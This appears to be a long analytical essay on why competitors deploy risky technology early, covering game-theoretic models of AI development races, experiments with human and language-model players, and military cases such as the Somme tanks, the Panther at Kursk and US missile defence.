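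The result depends on the assumption that the rival will deploy anyway, with the same chance of disaster. Suppose instead that the rival might not deploy if the other side waits, and that both sides get nothing if neither deploys. With a $200 billion disaster, waiting is better if the rival's chance of deploying is below 25%. With a $400 billion disaster, it is better if the chance is below 62.5%, and with a $2 trillion disaster, below 92.5%. When waiting might prevent the disaster, a worse disaster is again a stronger reason to wait. Tan's conclusion therefore applies to a side that is almost certain its rival is about to act. Tan defends the assumption by saying that the race is already under way, and cites Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in which cooperation can be stable if the sides choose before the race starts.

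A firm has even more reason to deploy first if it believes it is more careful than its rival. If it thinks its system has a 20% chance of causing the $200 billion disaster and its rival's has a 30% chance, going first seems to save it $20 billion in expected losses. If it were sure the rival would otherwise deploy, that saving would be enough to make it deploy a system with no commercial value. The firms most worried about disaster may therefore be the quickest to deploy. Both firms can believe they are the more careful one, though at least one must be wrong.

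### Changing the assumptions

Nobody has fitted these models to the observed behaviour of AI firms. They are more useful for showing which assumptions make a race dangerous. Three of these assumptions are especially doubtful for ordinary AI systems: that much of the harm falls on others, that the winner takes nearly everything, and that safety only slows a firm down.

If the deployer bears most of the harm from failures, racing does less harm but does not stop. In the preemption example, a firm that bears all of the harm still deploys early to win the prize, but by three months instead of six, and the total harm falls from $60 million to $30 million.

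Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, studied races in which a careless developer risks losing everything it has gained. Careless developers work *v* times as fast as careful ones but suffer such a setback with probability *p*. In a short race for a large prize, two equally fast developers split it, while a careless one beats a careful one. Everyone does better if all are careful, provided that

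*p* > 1 − 1/*v*

Developers in the model copy whatever earns more. When half of its opponents are careful, a careless developer earns in proportion to (1 − *p*)*v*(1 + ½), since it takes the whole prize from careful opponents and half from careless ones. A careful developer gets half the prize against other careful developers and nothing against careless ones. Carefulness therefore spreads only if *p* > 1 − 1/(3*v*).

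If carelessness makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, these cutoffs are 33% and 78%. When the chance of a setback is between them, careless development spreads even though everyone would do better if they were all careful. Below 33%, the developers as a group do better by being careless, so forcing them to be careful would leave them worse off. Han and colleagues report the same pattern when the developers share the setback, perhaps because a careful developer that loses a short race has little left to lose.

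**If the winner does not take everything**, competitors have less reason to hurry. In the preemption example, the date moves forward by six months when the prize is $30 million, but by only two when it is $10 million. In Gan's calibration, making the contest half as sensitive to an early arrival lengthens the race from 18 months to 29 and lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 49%. In Tan's model, the suicide region disappears if the loser gets a large enough share of the prize, about 44% in the example with a $200 billion disaster.

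The length of the race matters in a similar way. Han and colleagues find that when the final prize is far off, income earned along the way matters more, and careful developers usually do better. Many AI products fit this case fairly well. A company that sells a new model every few months earns money from each one, and the measured leads of about three months suggest that being first seldom wins a market permanently. But a firm convinced that the race will end soon with one winner will behave like the firms in the more dangerous models, even if it is wrong.

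**If safer systems are also more useful**, speed and safety conflict less. Armstrong and colleagues subtract a team's whole safety level from its score. If safety work also improves the product, so that only half the safety level is subtracted, the leader can double its safety level. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the chance of disaster then falls from 70% to 40%. If safety work doesn't lower the score at all, the leader can be completely safe.

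Making safety research more effective is different from making it useful to customers, and labs can undo some of the benefit by going faster. In Gan's model, making the research 25% more effective lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 63% if the labs keep their original speed. But they speed up, which raises the chance to 66%.

Safety and usefulness go together more closely for some failures than for others. Competition gives a firm a reason to fix failures that drive customers away, but customers won't pay much more to avoid hidden errors or a small chance of a disaster. Firms in a race are therefore most likely to cut the precautions whose absence customers don't notice.

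## Which actors are most willing to accept failures?

Competitors in the same race can have very different reasons to take risks. One that is slightly behind may see a risky system as its best chance of winning, while one that is far ahead can be careful without losing its lead.

### Laggards that gamble and laggards that give up

In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe model states that can deploy a new technology now or wait until they have learned how to reduce its risks. A failure harms both sides. If enmity is moderate, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. If enmity is high and the laggard is close behind, it deploys the technology without waiting to reduce the risks.

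A simpler example shows why enmity (*e*) and distance matter. It uses the payoffs from Armstrong and colleagues' race model: 1 for winning, 0 for a disaster and 1 − *e* for losing. The leader is careful, so a disaster can happen only if the laggard fields a risky system, which causes one 35% of the time. If the laggard has a chance *a* of winning when it waits, waiting is worth

1 − *e*(1 − *a*)

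If cutting corners raises its chance of winning to *b* when no disaster happens, that choice is worth

0.65 × [1 − *e*(1 − *b*)]

| Laggard | Enmity | Chance of winning if it waits (*a*) | Chance if it cuts corners (*b*) | Value of waiting | Value of cutting corners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close behind | 0.9 | 20% | 50% | 0.28 | **0.36** |
| Close behind | 0.5 | 20% | 50% | **0.60** | 0.49 |
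| Far behind | 0.9 | 2% | 5% | **0.12** | 0.09 |
| Has drawn level | 0.9 | 50% | 80% | **0.55** | 0.53 |

A laggard close behind a leader it hates cuts corners, because it sees losing as almost as bad as a disaster. If its enmity is only 0.5, it finds losing tolerable, so it waits. A laggard far behind also waits, because cutting corners would add only 3 percentage points to its chance of winning. One that has drawn level waits because it already has an even chance.

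*Safety Not Guaranteed* also finds that when a hostile laggard is close enough to gamble, the shared risk falls if it catches up, which agrees with the last row. Holding back a hostile rival can therefore make it safer or more dangerous, depending on how far back it is held. The measured leads of a few months between AI models suggest that the main followers are close enough to gamble. It is much harder to measure how much they and the leaders hate the thought of losing to each other.

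*Competitively Irresponsible* (2025) gives a reason to doubt that an actor's attitudes predict its behaviour. In its model of a contest, looser safety restrictions make a technology more powerful but also more likely to cause a catastrophe. If the players settle on fixed choices that none wants to change, they all choose the same level of restrictions, even if some care much more than others about winning. A cautious player in such a contest is therefore as dangerous as a reckless one, and an observer could not tell them apart by the technology they field.

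### How safer technology can add to the risk

In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that American drivers had largely cancelled out the benefits of safer cars by driving more dangerously. Economists call this risk compensation. The same thing can happen when researchers make a dangerous technology safer and someone who had avoided it decides to use it.

Suppose a firm can field a basic system worth $10 million with a 1% chance of disaster, or a powerful one worth $30 million with a 40% chance. A disaster wipes out the system's value and costs the firm another $60 million. In millions of dollars, the powerful system's expected value is 0.6 × 30 − 0.4 × 60 = −6, so the firm fields the basic one, whose expected value is 9.3. Researchers then halve the powerful system's chance of disaster to 20%. Its expected value is now 0.8 × 30 − 0.2 × 60 = 12, so the research leads the firm to switch,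 which raises the chance of disaster from 1% to 20%.

The firm is better off, but other people may not be. If a disaster also costs them $60 million, the switch reduces the combined value for everyone from $8.7 million to zero.

The research backfires only because the firm was not already using the powerful system. If it had been, halving the danger would have halved the risk. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe likewise find that risk compensation will weaken or reverse the effect of making the riskiest technologies safer when competitors are not deploying them.

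A large enough improvement still helps. If the powerful system's chance of disaster fell below 1%, the total risk would be lower than before the research began. Aviation seems to have gone through both stages. If airliners crashed as often as the first aeroplanes did, hardly anyone would fly, so few people would die in crashes. Early improvements led more people to fly, and later ones made each flight very safe.

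Models differ on how much of a safety improvement competitors would undo. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* presents a model by Trager, Stafford, Dafoe and others in which a safety breakthrough can leave deployed AI systems just as risky as before. In Gan's calibration, labs that sped up after improvements in safety research lost only about a quarter of the benefit.

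### A race between paired players

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in such a race. They recruited participants online and paired them, and each player ran a company. In every round, both players simultaneously chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a company forward 1 step, and Unsafe moved it 1.5. Unsafe also earned more points each round, 2 or 2.4 compared with 0.6 or 1 for Safe.

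The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, and averaged nine rounds. The player who was further ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players split them. But a winner or tied player could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. With a maximum of 60%, for example, a winner who had played Unsafe in half of the rounds had a 30% chance of losing everything.

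The table shows a player's average earnings when both players make the same choice in every round.

| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Unsafe against a Safe rival | Safe against an Unsafe rival | Both Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 5 | 61 |
| 60% | 59 | 49 | 5 | 27 |
| 90% | 59 | 12 | 5 | 7 |

At a 10% risk of a setback, Unsafe gives a higher payoff whatever the rival does. At 60% and 90%, a player limited to always playing Safe or always playing Unsafe does best by matching the rival. Players can also mix their choices. In a nine-round race against a rival who always plays Safe, a single Unsafe round would win the whole prize, with only a 10% chance of a setback even in the harshest version.

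Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main predictions before collecting the data. They expected less Unsafe play when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but found no significant difference. They also expected people's attitudes to risk, measured beforehand by a choice between gambles, to predict how they played, but these attitudes did not. They added the 10% version later.

Among the other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants, the clearest was that players tended to choose Unsafe after their rival had done so. For a player who was level with their rival and had just played Safe, the odds of playing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high when the rival had played Unsafe, enough to raise a 50% chance to 65%. Players who began with Unsafe also tended to choose it more often later.

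The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After both players had chosen Safe, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about a quarter lower for each step they were ahead. This result was only just significant (*p* = 0.048), and not significant when the researchers left out first-round choices (*p* = 0.113). For players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimated association was reversed. All these analyses were exploratory, so a new experiment is needed to confirm the patterns.

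Under the rules, a player who lost the race could also never suffer a setback, so a player who was behind risked nothing by making Unsafe moves unless it caught up. But a real company whose product injures people faces the consequences even if it is in last place.

An experiment with small sums at stake can show whether a suggested motive is strong enough to affect behaviour on its own. The players responded to a rival's risk-taking even though they had no shareholders, voters or national rivalry to worry about. But no one developed a technology without a rival, so the experiment can't show how much of the Unsafe play was due to competition. A failure also harmed only the player who took the risk, whereas the failures that matter most in debates about AI races would harm rivals and bystanders too. And each player could see the rival's progress and accumulated risk exactly, which states and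 firms rarely can.

An evolutionary model of the game, in which players copy successful strategies, predicted Unsafe play in 98% of choices at a maximum risk of 60% and 2% at 90%. People showed no comparable drop, which is a warning to anyone relying on penalties alone. The model came closer to their behaviour only when Fernández Domingos and Han assumed that players chose much more randomly.

### Language models in the same race

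In *Humans Are More Diverse* (August 2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues had seven language models play the two-player game. The table compares how often the models and the human participants chose Unsafe in the first five rounds.

| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| Humans | 56% |
| Three Gemini Flash models | 73–83% |

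People differed from one another far more than copies of most of the models did. When Pham and colleagues sorted the human players into four types, 39% were cautious starters and about half began aggressively. GPT-5-nano behaved like a cautious starter 99% of the time. If rival companies all took advice from the same model, they might all make the same choice, although this would be less likely with GPT-5.4-nano, which was more varied.

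A model's choices could also change with details that should not matter. In three- to five-player races, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe in 33% of decisions when last and 20% when leading. When the prompt described the company's executive as very willing to take risks, it instead chose Unsafe more often when leading (63%) than when last (50%). In another test, a different model's responses to changes in the story depended on which of two meaningless letters stood for Safe.

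Some of this behaviour may come from misunderstanding the game. Pham and colleagues gave their full comprehension test to only one model, the small Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the current state of the race only 37% of the time. Stronger models may do much better, but until their comprehension is tested, a high rate of Unsafe play is poor evidence of a preference for winning or a tolerance for risk.

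### Armed forces with too many commitments

An armed force can also gamble on an unproven capability because it has promised more than it can deliver. Kendrick Kuo, a political scientist at George Mason University, made this argument in his dissertation, *Military Magic*, and in the article *Dangerous Changes* (International Security, 2022). When a service's commitments grow while its resources shrink, its leaders look for a new capability that will let them do more with less. They lack the resources to keep the old methods as well, so they give them up before they have good evidence that the new capability works. In war they find that it can't do the job alone, and that the enemy can exploit the loss of the old methods.

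Whether a military service keeps its existing method can matter more than how often the new system fails. Suppose an army's existing method works 70% of the time and a new one works 60% of the time. If the army keeps both and they fail independently, at least one works 88% of the time. If it replaces the old method with the new one, its chance of success falls from 70% to 60%.

Kuo's main example is British armour. After the First World War, Britain had new territories in the Middle East to police, while its governments cut the army's budget. The army developed armoured brigades made almost entirely of tanks and expected them to fight with little help from infantry or artillery. The German army built its armoured forces around the combined-arms tactics of 1918, in which tanks, infantry and artillery supported one another.

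In North Africa from 1941, German units repeatedly drew British tanks towards hidden anti-tank guns, which infantry and artillery could have helped to destroy. British units had to relearn how to fight together during the campaign.

The comparison helps because both armies innovated with the same weapon, so innovation alone can't explain why one did better. But they also differed in other ways. In 1941 the British army issued no high-explosive shells for the gun that most of its tanks carried, which made anti-tank crews hard to attack even for a well-organised force. The German army had also been short of resources in the 1920s, when the Treaty of Versailles limited it to 100,000 men and banned tanks. Kuo's theory fits Germany better after 1933, when rearmament brought money and men.

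Kuo also compares American forces in strategic air warfare before and during the Korean War, and two reorganisations of US Army divisions between 1952 and 1965. One of these produced the "pentomic" division, which had five battle groups meant to survive on a nuclear battlefield, and the army abandoned it within a few years. Stephen Rosen's earlier study of innovation, *Winning the Next War* (1991), reported no clear cases of bad innovation in the American military. The disagreement may be partly about definitions, since many scholars have counted a change as an innovation only if it improved performance. Kuo's three selected comparisons show that harmful innovation can happen, but not how common it is.

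The British armour case is also weak evidence about deliberately accepting failures, because many of the officers who favoured all-tank formations sincerely believed they would work. In Kuo's theory, a shortage of resources makes leaders commit before testing such beliefs, which explains overconfidence better than calculated risk. According to Schar School's *When a Military Innovates, Is It Always an Improvement?* (2025), Kuo is now also concerned with whether drones, AI and cyber weapons could make armed forces weaker. The danger is probably greatest where a force cuts experienced staff to pay for AI, because it then loses both the old method and the people who could notice the new one failing.

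### Who gains from speed inside an organisation

Early fielding may benefit the people who decide on it even if it harms their organisation. A programme manager who reports a worrying test result is certain to cause a delay and may miss a promotion. A manager who keeps quiet suffers only if the system later fails, investigators trace the failure to the missing warning, and the manager is still in the job. If the chances of these are 30%, 50% and 40%, the manager faces a 6% risk of blame. The manager's share of the loss can therefore be very small even when the organisation suffers from every failure.

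Actors are more tempted to stay silent about failures when they face a fixed deadline or control the test results. Managers of the V-22 programme skipped 70 tests under schedule pressure. Later, in January 2001, the US Marine Corps removed the commander of its V-22 training squadron after an allegation that he had told staff to falsify maintenance records. Congress had already tried to separate those who test weapons from those who build them by creating an independent testing office in the Pentagon in 1983.

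People can also be sincerely too hopeful. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* describes a pattern in American military purchasing: planners overestimate a technology's short-term effects and underestimate its long-term ones. It recommends independent reviews and staged funding, which would make a hopeful forecast cheaper to correct. Since 1945, American planners have repeatedly looked to new technology for an edge, so officials who promise such an edge have a receptive audience.

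Other incentives encourage caution. The Strategy Bridge's *Innovation and the Challenger Mentality* argues that military bureaucracies prefer proven methods because they are familiar and easier to defend when money is at stake. An officer who loses with standard equipment can say that anyone would have done the same, but one who tries something new and loses may get the blame personally. This caution would make an organisation too slow to adopt useful systems.

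The same organisation can field an unready system or reject a ready one, depending on who has the final say. Officials who run a new programme gain by declaring it ready, while the units that would have to use it gain by refusing it. A leader who orders every unit to adopt AI by a certain date removes the users' power to refuse, which is one of the main checks on an unready system.

### Democracies and autocracies

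Voters can punish a government for getting its own soldiers killed, which should make democracies less willing to field unreliable weapons. *Bear Any Burden?* (Benjamin Valentino, Paul Huth and Sarah Croco, 2010) gives this some indirect support. It found that highly democratic states lose fewer soldiers and civilians in wars than other states do. The paper attributes this partly to their having stronger forces and allies and fighting away from home, so the finding does not show that democracies insist on more reliable equipment.

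In *Targeting Civilians in War* (2008), Alexander Downes found that democracies were at least as likely as other states to attack enemy civilians in long, costly wars. This suggests that a government's willingness to accept failures depends less on its general tolerance for failure than on who suffers from them. A democracy may be careful with a system that endangers its own pilots but much less careful with one that misidentifies people abroad, who can't vote in its elections.

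Democracies also take risks with their own people when officials are under pressure. In January 1986 NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger although engineers at the company that made its boosters had advised against it because of the cold. All seven astronauts died. A presidential commission investigated and published its findings within five months.

In October 1960 Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, who commanded the Soviet Union's missile forces, kept crews working around a faulty, fully fueled missile, hoping to launch it before a national holiday. It exploded, killing Nedelin and dozens of others. The Soviet government said he had died in a plane crash and did not admit the truth until 1989. A simple count of known failures could therefore make autocracies look more careful than they are.

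## What happened when armed forces fielded weapons that were not ready?

Armed forces have often fielded weapons that they knew were unfinished. The British tanks of 1916, the German Panther tank of 1943 and the American missile interceptors of 2004 all fit this description, at least in part. By contrast, Britain had a way of blinding German radar but left it unused for more than a year, and the US Navy relied on a nuclear warhead whose worst defect appeared only after submarines had taken it to sea.

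### British tanks on the Somme

The British army suffered more than 57,000 casualties on 1 July 1916, the first day of its offensive on the Somme. The tank offered a way to crush barbed wire and destroy the machine guns behind it. The army's commander in France, Douglas Haig, had wanted tanks for the opening attack, but they were not ready. Jankowski's *The first tanks and the Battle of Somme* explains that Haig was determined to use them before the autumn rains made the ground even worse. According to The Tank Museum's *Tanks at Flers*, his staff argued for waiting until there were enough for a mass attack.

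Haig knew he had only a few dozen untried tanks. Their crews had been training on them since June, and many of the men had never seen battle. He could have waited, because the offensive had already gone on for ten weeks without them.

The army assigned 49 tanks to the attack of 15 September. Seventeen broke down or got stuck before reaching the start line, and another 14 dropped out after it, so only 18 went into action. The National Army Museum's *Attack of the tanks* gives a lower figure of 15 tanks entering no-man's-land.

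The tanks' failures also harmed the infantry. British infantry advanced behind a creeping barrage, a line of shellfire that moved ahead of them and kept German machine gunners under cover. The artillery left wide gaps in the barrage to avoid hitting the tanks, and the German defences in those gaps survived. At High Wood the infantry overtook the slow tanks and suffered huge losses to machine guns. The army had given up a working method in those gaps before the new one was proven, which is the danger Kuo describes in his theory of harmful innovation.

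The British captured the villages of Flers and Courcelette and advanced about 2,500 yards on a three-mile front. Jankowski thinks the tanks hardly affected the outcome. Haig was more impressed. He said that the army had taken its objectives wherever tanks advanced and failed where they did not, and he told the tanks' supporters to "make as many more tanks as you can". His comparison overstates the tanks' effect, since the ones that kept going were probably on easier ground.

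Winston Churchill, an early promoter of the tank, complained that Haig had wasted the advantage of surprise, and some tank officers later agreed. Haig's defenders replied that the army could learn to use tanks only by trial and error. By the Battle of the Ancre in November, the army had learned to send the tanks behind the infantry, so the artillery no longer had to leave gaps in its barrage for them. At Cambrai a year later, 360 tanks broke several miles into the German defences.

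The army could have learned some of these lessons in training. One gunner recalled "little or no co-operation between the infantry and the tanks", which joint exercises could have improved. Secrecy protected the surprise, but it made the tanks less effective in battle because it made such exercises difficult. Most of Haig's immediate subordinates had not heard of the tank until August.

The German High Command concluded from the Somme that tanks had no future. German troops received armour-piercing bullets and later an anti-tank rifle, but by the armistice Germany could field only 45 tanks against the Allies' 3,500. Jankowski argues that the tanks' poor start helped the British at Cambrai by making the Germans complacent. Haig could hardly have planned on the Germans drawing the wrong conclusion, so this benefit was luck.

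### What surprise is worth

The decision rule for early fielding leaves out the loss of surprise. Suppose 50 tanks would gain one mile now, and 400 tanks would gain six miles a year later if the enemy had never seen a tank, but only four if it had. Attacking both times would gain five miles, and waiting would gain six. Attacking early is then worthwhile only if its lessons add more than a mile to the second attack.

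The critics were right that 49 tanks were too few, but even if Britain had waited, the surprise they wanted to save would probably not have lasted until Cambrai. France was building its own tanks and first used them in April 1917. Britain had only about 60 tanks for its attack at Arras that month, and could not have sent hundreds into battle before the second half of the year. Unless the two allies had agreed to wait for each other, the Germans would have seen tanks before any mass attack.

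An army can also surprise an enemy that already knows about its weapon, and can do so repeatedly, by varying the time and place of its attacks. The Germans at Cambrai had known about tanks for fourteen months, but they did not expect an attack there that day.

### Window, a weapon kept in reserve

By 1942 British scientists had shown that bombers could hide from radar by dropping strips of metal foil. A strip half as long as the radar's wavelength reflects its signal strongly, so a cloud of strips fills the operator's screen with false echoes. The German Würzburg radar, which guided anti-aircraft guns and night fighters, used a wavelength of about 53 centimetres, so the strips had to be about 27 centimetres long.

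The foil, code-named Window, was cheap and it worked. British leaders held it back because German engineers could copy it as soon as they picked up a strip, and the Luftwaffe could then use it against British radar. German engineers had already made the same discovery, and Hermann Göring had restricted work on it for fear that the British would find out.

Bomber Command first dropped Window foil over Hamburg on the night of 24 July 1943. It lost 12 of 791 bombers, or 1.5%, compared with about 6% in its earlier raids on the city. At the old rate it would have lost about 47, so Window may have saved some 35 bombers and their crews. The Hamburg raids of that week killed more than 30,000 people on the ground.

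The Germans adapted within months. Their fighters began hunting bombers by sight above burning cities, then received a new radar with a longer wavelength. On a raid against Nuremberg in March 1944, Bomber Command lost 95 of 795 aircraft, or 12%.

The physicist R. V. Jones, who headed scientific intelligence at the Air Ministry, had pressed for Window to be used sooner. His case is strong for the last months of the delay, when Britain was dropping far more bombs than Germany and had more to gain if both sides used foil. The Luftwaffe used foil when it bombed Britain in early 1944, but it had too few bombers to do much harm.

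There was nevertheless a reason to wait, because a trick the enemy will soon counter is worth most when the force using it is large. Bomber Command could send roughly twice as many aircraft in mid-1943 as in early 1942, so the same fall in its loss rate saved about twice as many crews per raid. But in the meantime it had lost many crews whom Window might have saved.

### The Panther at Kursk

In April 1943 Hitler ordered preparations for a German attack on the Soviet lines around Kursk, to begin as early as 3 May. He repeatedly postponed it, finally to 5 July. One of his main reasons was to wait for the Panther, a new tank with a powerful long-range gun and thick sloping frontal armour, but it was still not ready when the attack began.

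The Panther's faults were well known, and factories had to rebuild the first batches in the spring. Heinz Guderian, the inspector general of armoured troops, wrote in his memoir *Panzer Leader* that he warned Hitler in May that the faults were unlikely to be fixed in time. In June, by his account, he told Hitler that the tank was not ready for the front. Generals often present themselves as having been right in their memoirs, but the rebuilding confirms that the army knew of the problems.

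Thomas Jentz's *Germany's Panther Tank* (1995) reproduces Guderian's report on the Panthers. Of the 200 the army sent, 184 were ready for action on 5 July and about 40 were two days later. The table shows where all 200 were on the evening of 10 July.

| Condition | Panthers |
|---|---|
| In action at the front | 10 |
| Destroyed | 25 |
| Awaiting repair after hits or mines | 56 |
| Awaiting repair after breakdowns | 44 |
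| Repaired and on the way back | about 40 |
| Not yet recovered from the battlefield | about 25 |

Enemy fire destroyed 23 of the 25 lost Panthers, and the other two caught fire on the way to the battle. Of the tanks lost or out of action for a known cause, Soviet guns and mines accounted for 79 and mechanical faults for 46. Breakdowns were only part of the problem, contrary to the popular story, although a tank that stops under fire is easier to hit. After less than a week, mechanical faults had put almost a quarter of the new force out of action.

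The postponement may have hurt the German attack more than the breakdowns did. Soviet commanders expected the attack and used the extra two months to dig more lines of trenches and bring up reserves. By July they had laid close to a million mines. The 200 Panthers were only about 8% of the roughly 2,500 tanks and assault guns in the German attack, so most of the force was waiting for a small part of it. The Panther was not the only reason for the delay, because the army also needed time to refill worn-out divisions. An attack in May might also have failed.

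Hitler thus suffered both from waiting and from fielding an unready weapon. A two-month delay can be worthwhile if engineers use it to remove the defects and the enemy does not gain more from it.

The Panther's gun proved excellent at long range, and later versions of the tank were more reliable. The fighting at Kursk probably contributed little to that improvement, since tests in Germany had already revealed most of the mechanical faults. The Soviet army examined the Panthers wrecked in the battle and found that their side armour was much weaker than the front. In early 1944 it began fielding a T-34 tank with a larger gun, partly in response to the new German tanks.

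### American missile interceptors

Ground-based Midcourse Defense (GMD) is the American system for stopping long-range missiles. A rocket carries a "kill vehicle" into space, where it must steer itself into the incoming warhead at a closing speed of up to 10 kilometres a second. In December 2002 President George W. Bush announced that the United States would begin fielding missile defences (White House, *President Announces Progress in Missile Defense Capabilities*, 2002). He gave the Pentagon until 2004 to do so.

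Of these cases, this one has the clearest evidence that officials knew the weapon was not ready. *Missile Defense* (2004), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), recounts that the Pentagon's test director reviewed the system in 2000 and concluded that the results supported further development but not deployment. Two of the three attempts to hit a target had failed. GAO added that no component had yet been flight-tested in the form the Pentagon would deploy. Donald Rumsfeld, the Secretary of Defense, called the planned system "a very preliminary, modest capability".

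Another test failed in the month of Bush's announcement because a broken pin in a circuit kept the kill vehicle from separating from its rocket. At a Pentagon briefing on the day of the announcement, an official said that programmes learn from their failures as well as their successes (CNN transcript, 2002).

The government said it was hurrying because of the threat from states such as North Korea. Critics suspected a political motive, and the Carnegie Endowment (2002) charged that the system no longer had to work, as long as the government deployed something before the next presidential election. The date is consistent with both that motive and a sincere fear of attack, so it proves neither. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Technical Realities* (2004) warned that summer that the system would have no demonstrated ability to defend the country.

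The Missile Defense Agency, which runs the programme, installed its first interceptors in 2004. GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2005) described the system's performance as "uncertain and unverified". GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2006) reported that the agency had installed 10 of its 20 planned interceptors but had not yet completed a successful test of the whole system. In two tests the interceptor never left the ground. Investigators traced one of these failures to a corroded part and an outdated component, both of which simple checks would have caught.

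The agency's auditors found that the kill vehicle's manufacturer could not build a consistent and reliable product. Programme officials recommended removing the first nine interceptors from their silos to replace suspect parts. They told GAO that they had become inattentive to weaknesses in quality control as they sped up the schedule. The agency had deliberately accepted some risks, but the rush also created defects it had not chosen to accept.

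### The price of building while testing

GMD is a standard example of concurrency, which means producing and fielding a weapon while engineers are still developing and testing it. Advocates of concurrency hope to meet an urgent need sooner, keep the technology from becoming obsolete and give factories steady work. But the more units the factory has built before anyone finds a design fault, the more the fault costs to fix.

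GAO's *Missile Defense* (2012) reports that the Missile Defense Agency committed to a second version of its interceptor in 2004, before it had finished developing the first. The new interceptor failed both of its attempts to hit a target in 2010, the second time because of a design fault. The agency had received 12 of them by the time it halted deliveries, and had used two in tests. Officials expected to pay about $18 million to repair each of the other ten, or $180 million in all.

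The repairs cost less than the extra testing. The agency had expected to confirm the new version's performance with a single flight test costing $236 million. After two failures, an investigation and two further tests, the cost had reached about $976 million, or about $740 million more than planned. Repairs brought the total extra cost to about $920 million. The new interceptor first hit a target in June 2014, ten years after the agency committed to producing it.

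Concurrency also makes production harder to stop. Halting a line leaves workers idle and may drive suppliers out of business, so managers have a reason to keep building a weapon that has just failed a test. When GMD deliveries stopped, the agency brought forward upgrades of older interceptors, which also had problems, partly to keep the line going. The agency's director told Congress in 2011 that the interceptors in the field were "more akin to prototypes" than to production missiles.

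The Pentagon had already seen this happen in another missile defence programme, THAAD, which protects against shorter-range missiles. Flight tests began in 1995, and eight of the first nine revealed problems. The pressure to field the system early nearly led to its cancellation. Its managers then switched to proving each technology before moving to the next stage, and later tests went better. The comparison is imperfect because THAAD's task is easier than GMD's, but it suggests that the schedule caused part of the trouble.

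GMD has improved. In March 2019, two interceptors launched together succeeded against a long-range target, according to Defense Daily's *GAO Sees MDA Improvements But Still Wary Of NGI*. But the threat has grown too. According to a statement at an April 2026 hearing of the Senate Armed Services Committee, the present defence is limited and becoming less effective against more advanced missiles. The agency is developing a replacement interceptor, but GAO's *Missile Defense* (2024) found that the agency had left significant risks in that programme unaddressed.

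### Is some defence better than none?

Rumsfeld defended the deployment as better than nothing. The Arms Control Association reports that he wanted to field some capability and improve it in steps instead of waiting 20 years for a finished system. He had said earlier that a missile defence did not have to be perfect, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS).

His argument is sound if the early system costs little more than the later one would. Suppose a missile attack would do $1 trillion of harm and has a 0.1% chance of happening each year, and that the early system would stop it one time in five. Fielding the system two years sooner is then worth $400 million, which is less than the $920 million that the second interceptor's extra tests and repairs cost. If the chance of attack is 1% a year, the same two years are worth $4 billion, well over the extra cost. The government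 had no good way to estimate that chance. North Korea did not successfully test a missile that could reach the American mainland until 2017, but nobody in 2002 could be sure it would take that long.

A weak defence can also do harm if the leader it protects overestimates it. A president who thinks the system stops nine missiles out of ten may take risks in a crisis that would be reckless if it stops only one in five. The advantage of having a weak defence therefore depends on telling the president how poor it is.

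### Can a weapon that may not work still deter?

A weapon can influence an enemy without working. *Reasons for Nuclear Testing* (Fetter, 1992) distinguishes a weapon's reliability, how well it really performs, from confidence, how well the people responsible for it believe it performs. Deterrence depends on belief. If each side is convinced that the other's weapons work, both are deferred from attacking, and they would find out whether the weapons worked only if deterrence failed. Rumsfeld made a similar point to senators in 2001, saying that deterrence concerns "what's in the minds of people who might do you harm", according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP).

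The W47, the warhead of the US Navy's first Polaris missiles, comes close to a real test of this idea. The Navy took Polaris to sea in 1960, four years after starting the programme, and Naval Gazing's *Nuclear Weapons at Sea* (2021) calls the first missiles "essentially prototypes". The warhead had a known safety problem. An accident that set off its conventional explosive at a single point might cause a nuclear explosion. A moratorium on nuclear tests from 1958 to 1961 prevented the designers from developing a safer version, so they added a mechanical safety device.

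Miller, Brown and Alonso (1987) report in *Report to Congress on Stockpile Reliability* that corrosion gradually stopped a device in one type of warhead from moving fully into the armed position. Inspections showed that "a large fraction" of the warheads would be duds, and that the number was growing as they aged. The laboratory eventually replaced the part of the warhead that needed the device. The report gives no percentage. Some histories say that three quarters of one version would have been duds in 1966, but the laboratory's own account does not confirm this.

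The designers had "every confidence" in the W47, and other weapons had used similar devices successfully. The Navy knew that it was hurrying the missile and that the warhead needed a safety device, but it did not know that the warheads would fail. Like the Comet airliner, the W47 is therefore evidence about overconfidence, not about deliberately accepting failures. In May 1962 a submarine fired a Polaris missile in a live test, and its W47 warhead exploded as intended. This seemed to justify the designers' confidence, but that warhead was still fairly new, and a single test would have had a one in four chance of succeeding even if three quarters of the warheads had been duds.

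The defect probably did not weaken deterrence, because there is no sign that Soviet leaders knew of it. Deterrence might have held even if they had known. Each submarine carried 16 missiles. If three quarters of the warheads were duds, an average of four per submarine would still have worked, and if the warheads failed independently, the chance that all 16 were duds would be about 1%. A government that could not bear to lose one city would still have been deterred.

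A defence has much less room for failure than a threat of retaliation. If five warheads are fired and the defence stops each one 80% of the time, at least one gets through about two times in three. North Korea could also read about GMD's weaknesses in GAO's public reports. An enemy might still hesitate because it cannot be sure its missile would get through, but the prospect of American retaliation would deter it far more. The absence of an attack since 2004 is weak evidence that GMD deters attacks, because there was no attack before 2004 either.

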